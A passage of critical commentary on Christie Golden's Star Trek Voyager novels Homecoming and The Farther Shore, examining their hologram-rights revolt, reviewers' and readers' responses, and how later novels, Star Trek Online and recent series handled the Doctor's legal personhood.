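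Baines's cruelty is harder to excuse than the gap in the argument. He enslaves people to teach them that slavery is wrong, and his victims are prison employees who did not send anyone to the mines. He could reply that he lets them go, while Starfleet never lets the miners go. But if it is wrong to use a person as a tool, it is wrong to use Andropov that way, even briefly and for a good cause. If Allyson is a person and joined in freely, she let a man suffer for her under false pretences. That would be evidence of a mind, as the Doctor's disobedience was in "Author, Author", though it would not be to her credit.

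Iden had used a similar method on the Doctor. His followers switched the Doctor off and loaded another hologram's memories into him, so that he experienced being hunted. DeCandido says they "pretty much torture" him to make a point, and the experience left him somewhat more sympathetic to them. Since the memories came from a real victim, the Doctor learned what the Hirogen had done, whereas Andropov's desert was invented.

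"Flesh and Blood" also has a counterpart to Allyson, but one who befriends a captive without deception. Iden kidnaps B'Elanna Torres, Voyager's chief engineer, who at first refuses to help her captors. She comes to see one of them, Kejal, a hologram who has taught herself engineering, as a good person trying to make a better life. Torres is a prisoner too, so the friendship doesn't begin freely, but she knows from the start that Kejal is a hologram, and no one fakes a death to win her sympathy. Later Kejal turns against Iden, her own leader, because she is not a killer. That moral choice gives Torres much better grounds for respect than Allyson gives Andropov.

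DeCandido calls Iden's decline into murder "a narrative cheat" that makes the Doctor's choice easier and the arguments less convincing. Golden also makes her heroes' choice somewhat easier, because Baines's methods are so bad that they can reject him without answering his arguments. But she at least leaves it uncertain whether he is a murderer.

Near the end of *The Farther Shore*, Montgomery reports that Starfleet has found Baines's body and that he apparently killed himself. Andropov comes home from his first day back at work to Allyson's embrace and a welcome from a hologram of Baines. The Baines who came to Andropov's house and the one in the desert were also holograms, so it is unclear how long the real Baines had been dead. Derkanus does not say whether the copy has his memories. The hologram now leading the movement may be a new person who shares Baines's face and opinions, if he was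 right about holograms, or just a recording if he was wrong.

### The copies left behind

Janeway's rescue depends on holograms, and nobody in the story seems to consult them. When Covington's side sends for Seven and Icheb, a hologram impersonating Kaz wakes their doubles from stasis, and all three walk out the door and disappear. The medical hologram in the Doctor's cell makes what Derkanus calls a "suicide run". The Doctor then sends a signal, and the remaining holograms in the prison end their own programs.

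Derkanus doesn't say whether these holograms are self-aware, so any charge of hypocrisy against the heroes is an interpretation. The copies may have been no more conscious than the work aids that Iden stole, in which case ending them was no worse than closing a file. "Suicide" may also be too strong a word, because a program that stops running can start again if someone has kept it. But colleagues could mistake these holograms for trained officers, and the one in the Doctor's cell may well have been a Mark One, the model whose rights were in dispute. If the holograms were persons who understood the plan and volunteered, they died bravely for a prisoner they had never met. If they were persons but had no choice, the Doctor's friends saved him by treating other holograms as expendable, much as Starfleet did.

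In Covington's office, the heroes meet one more medical hologram, which points a phaser at them. They know the Doctor so well that they guess it will share his pride, and they play on its vanity until they can disable the projectors in the room. They could plead self-defence, but the trick works only because of that guess.

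## What reviewers and later stories made of it

Reviewers have said little about the holograms who shut themselves down for the Doctor's sake. Their main complaint about the revolt is that the second novel, *The Farther Shore*, drops it. Bundy, the earliest reviewer, covered both books for TrekToday in June 2003 and had different objections. She reads Star Trek for escape and finished the second novel feeling "disgust". She did not want to read about child abuse, tortured innocents, or a Starfleet staffed by "a bunch of paranoid morons". She could accept subtle social commentary but found Golden's heavy-handed. She summarises the hologram uprising without judging it separately, though she says Data's part feels forced into the story.

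Earl Green admired *Homecoming* for much the same quality that put Bundy off. In his 2008 review for theLogBook, *Star Trek: Voyager: Homecoming*, he complained that modern Star Trek fiction kept avoiding touchy subjects and called this the best Star Trek novel he had read in years. But he was thinking of detention without charge. He mentioned the revolt only in his plot summary, where he called its leader "a fanatical hologram rights activist". He reviewed only the first book and praised it partly for what it promised.

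At Boundary's Edge reviewed both novels in 2022. It gave *Homecoming* three stars out of five, finding it overstuffed but singling out hologram rights as the thread it most wanted to see continued. It gave *The Farther Shore* two stars, complaining that the most interesting thread is "all but abandoned" and the enslavement of sentient technology is "swept under the rug in favour of more Borg".

Dan Gunther came to a similar view. He discussed the sequel, *The Farther Shore*, with two other fans in TrekLit's *Literary Treks 240* (2018). In a short Goodreads review that November, he said the book had several interesting ideas but took none of them in a satisfying direction.

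George L. Thomas gave *Homecoming* seven out of ten and its sequel, *The Farther Shore*, eight. He found the Doctor's involvement in the rights plot "very organic" in the first book and his fight for recognition compelling in the second, though he thought the sequel tried to fit in too much. His praise is compatible with the complaints that Golden lost track of the miners, because Thomas was writing about the Doctor as a character.

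### What readers thought

Goodreads users generally like both novels. On June 10, 2026, *Homecoming* had 3,043 ratings, 69 percent of them four or five stars. On May 9, *The Farther Shore* had 2,464 ratings, 67 percent of them four or five stars. Both averages work out to about 3.9 out of five. However, most people who pick up a Voyager novel already like Voyager, and those who disliked *Homecoming* were presumably less likely to read and rate its sequel. The ratings also cover each book as a whole, and many of the enthusiastic reviews are about the crew's reunions with their families.

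The written reviews are more informative about the revolt, and reviewers of *The Farther Shore* objected for years that it achieved little. In 2012, Gilliam wrote on Goodreads that the rebellion had more interesting possibilities than the other plots and that Golden handled it worst. Tsana Dolichva thought in 2016 that it "sort of fizzled out". In 2017, Nate Morse complained that half the book was about the uprising and nothing came of it. Matthew said in 2019 that it "goes nowhere", and Chris said in 2020 that it "kind of peters out". The reviewers disagree about how much space Golden gave the revolt.

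Some readers didn't want the hologram rights plot. Liz, on Goodreads, listed it among the storylines she was already sick of from television, and Heylin Le found the parallel with a slave rebellion "laughably contrived". Erica liked the ethical question but said she wanted to enjoy the story more than she did.

The most detailed suggestion for a better book came from Taaya, who proposed a court case with witnesses from three crews in August 2019, after reading only *Homecoming*. She thought the whole story could have been about hologram rights, without a conspiracy. In her version, the Enterprise crew could have cited Data, who had already won his own case, and the trial would have kept Voyager's crew together while they struggled to settle on Earth.

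It would have made a more focused novel, but more witnesses might not have changed the result. The arbitrator in "Author, Author" believed the Doctor's friends and still had doubts, which testimony about Vic Fontaine would not have removed. Taaya's witnesses could have shown that the Doctor was not an isolated case. But to win, his side would also have had to argue that a court should protect a being whose inner life it cannot verify, as Picard had argued for Data.

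### Was it right to leave the question open?

Golden can fairly be defended for only setting the problem up in *Homecoming*, since the book stops soon after Montgomery orders the Mark Ones reprogrammed. At Boundary's Edge makes the same allowance. That defence doesn't apply to *The Farther Shore*, which came out a month later as the second half of the same story and had enough space to finish the Borg plot.

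A better defence is that an open question leaves room for sequels. Paul Riches, reviewing both books on Goodreads in 2021, said readers could tell that hologram rights would be "around way beyond these twin books". Golden does seem to have been preparing for more, since the last chapters leave a hologram of Baines in the dead man's place and give the Doctor a new book whose title is a demand for justice.

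Still, Golden could have left the Doctor's legal status open and shown what the strike changed, such as whether the miners went back to work or Starfleet withdrew the reprogramming order. A reader on LibraryThing complains that both main plots are "neatly resolved with no indication of consequences". Both this complaint and the seemingly opposite one on Goodreads fit the book, because the emergency is over by the last page but the grievance that caused it remains.

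### The later novels

Golden's two novels belong to a series of linked Star Trek books in which events had lasting consequences. Jason Pettus, who is reading the series in order, counts in his Goodreads review 134 titles between 2001 and 2021. Later authors could therefore take up the Doctor's case, and Golden had the first chance in her next Voyager story, the two-part *Spirit Walk*.

Golden told a different story in *Spirit Walk*, in which Voyager sets out again under Chakotay. The new crew includes Jarem Kaz, the physician who, according to a Goodreads reader, had protested against the reprogramming. The Doctor stays behind. Chris, a Goodreads reviewer who had wondered whether later books would return to the holograms, reports that the Doctor and Seven appear "only very briefly" in the second part, *Enemy of My Enemy*.

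Keith DeCandido's *Articles of the Federation*, another novel in the run, came closer to the issue, but its hearing was about an android. In his *Star Trek* recap of "The Measure of a Man", DeCandido explains that Bruce Maddox, who once wanted to take Data apart, appears before the Federation Council in that novel to keep another android, B-4, from being taken apart. According to Memory Delta Wiki's *The Doctor*, the Doctor testifies at a hearing on B-4's rights in 2380 because he too had outgrown his original design.

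Whether it regarded that witness as a person is unclear. Memory Delta Wiki states that he had been declared a person before the hearing, but further down states that he still had not been by 2389. The contradiction probably arises because the wiki combines novels, a video game and television into a single biography.

Kirsten Beyer, who took over the Voyager novels after Golden, made the Doctor chief medical officer of a hospital ship that he helped to develop. She also returned to the danger that Montgomery's order had raised. According to the same wiki, Lewis Zimmerman secretly reprograms the Doctor to forget his old feelings for Seven of Nine, who has begun a relationship with someone else. Zimmerman believes this will help the Doctor move on and make him more efficient. Janeway and Chakotay think it is wrong but have no legitimate grounds to object.

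Beyer thus used the gap Golden had left, which supports the argument about sequels. Zimmerman is fond of the Doctor and takes far less from him than Montgomery had planned to, but he doesn't ask his permission, and the Doctor's friends can only disapprove. Later, when an alien mind is trying to possess a fellow officer, the Doctor tricks it into entering him instead, traps it among his memories of Seven and deletes them. He loses more than Zimmerman took, but this time he makes the decision himself.

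### The lawsuit in Star Trek Online

The Doctor finally goes to court in *Star Trek Online*, a multiplayer game whose version of the years after *Voyager* is separate from the novels'. According to BreezeWiki's *The Doctor*, he comes home in 2378 in the game's background history, and four years later Starfleet wants to confiscate his mobile emitter and study it. He sues and at first wins because of the precedent set by Data's case, which Tuvok never cited in *Homecoming*.

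The case reopens a year later because Louvois's ruling on Data implied that the Doctor was not Starfleet's property but did not establish that he was sentient. By 2389 the Soong Foundation, which campaigns for artificial beings, is representing him. It widens the suit to cover every sentient artificial being in the Federation, hoping to free the 600 other Mark Ones in the dilithium mines.

The 22nd Mobile Daedalus Wiki, another fan site, has a timeline of what appears to be the same suit. The foundation tells the court that its witnesses cannot testify, because they need holographic projectors to appear and the rules forbid remote testimony. In 2391 the Federation Supreme Court sides with a group of holonovel publishers and programmers, holding that a law called the Acts of Cumberland doesn't apply to holograms that are not sentient. It sends the suit back to a lower court to define sentience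 in law. The publishers' lawyer is Phillipa Louvois, who had once given Data the right to choose.

Five years after the Soong Foundation took up his defence, the Judge Advocate rules that the Doctor is sentient and may choose how he wants to live. Readers of *The Farther Shore* had found this decision missing. It goes further than Louvois's ruling on Data because it includes a finding that the Doctor is sentient. The suit was on behalf of all artificial beings, but according to BreezeWiki none of the other Mark Ones go free, so the victory is again for one famous officer, as it was in Data's case.

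That may be frustrating, but it is plausible. A commenter posting as ChristopherLBennett on DeCandido's recap of "Author, Author" argues that societies have never automatically extended one group's civil rights to the next, and that each group has had to fight for its own. The miners have an especially hard fight because they never had a chance to acquire a career or a circle of friends, which were the Doctor's best evidence.

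In 2395 the Doctor accepts a commission as a lieutenant commander at the research facility on Galor IV, where he lets Starfleet's engineers study the emitter after all. He had fought over the device for twelve years even though he was willing to share it. Memory Delta Wiki quotes his explanation that he "needed Starfleet to respect" him.

### Back on television

Later television has covered the years after Voyager's voyage without following the novels. Tilly and Susan Bridges wrote IDW's 2025 comic *Homecoming*, which shares only its title with Golden's book. They told Villordsutch (2025), in *Inside IDW's Star Trek*, that the old novel continuity had more or less ended and did not affect their story. Current writers therefore do not treat Baines's strike as part of Star Trek's history.

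In February 2025, a Goodreads reviewer named Alejandro wrote that *Star Trek: Picard* had stolen four of Golden's ideas: artificial beings who revolt for recognition, impostors who replace Starfleet staff, a Borg infection on Earth and a new Borg Queen. He treats the resemblances as proof but gives no other evidence that the show's writers used the novels. They could have found most of the material in older episodes, as Golden did. "Flesh and Blood" had a hologram revolt, and shape-shifters impersonated Starfleet officers in *Deep Space Nine*.

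For the Doctor, the revolt is also the weakest of the four parallels, because the rebels in *Picard* are androids. The heroes' own ship has a medical hologram, and DeCandido objects in his *Star Trek* recap that the series treats artificial minds in artificial bodies as something to outlaw but those in holographic bodies as completely different.

The Doctor returned in the second season of the animated series *Star Trek: Prodigy*. *The Doctor (Star Trek)*, an encyclopedia article on the character, describes him there as chief medical officer of a new Voyager, a mentor to its young passengers and an accomplished holonovelist. He sometimes takes a station on the bridge. He also helps install a hologram of Janeway on another ship, with an upgrade that lets her take command.

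In *Star Trek: Starfleet Academy* (2026), the Doctor is still serving more than eight centuries later, as a teacher and a ship's physician. One of his students, SAM, comes from a race of holograms. When she breaks down, he learns that her makers programmed her without a childhood, which left her unable to cope with trauma. Her makers rebuild her, and he spends seventeen years on her home world raising her as his daughter, while two weeks pass on Earth. Before this, he had avoided attachments because he outlives everyone he cares about.

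*The Doctor (Star Trek)* mentions no ruling on his legal status in either series. His rank and duties don't establish that he is legally a person, since he was also a chief medical officer when the arbitrator declined to call him one. SAM's place at the academy is a more hopeful sign, because Starfleet has admitted a hologram as a student with a future of her own to prepare for, whereas it activated the Doctor to serve as a backup physician.
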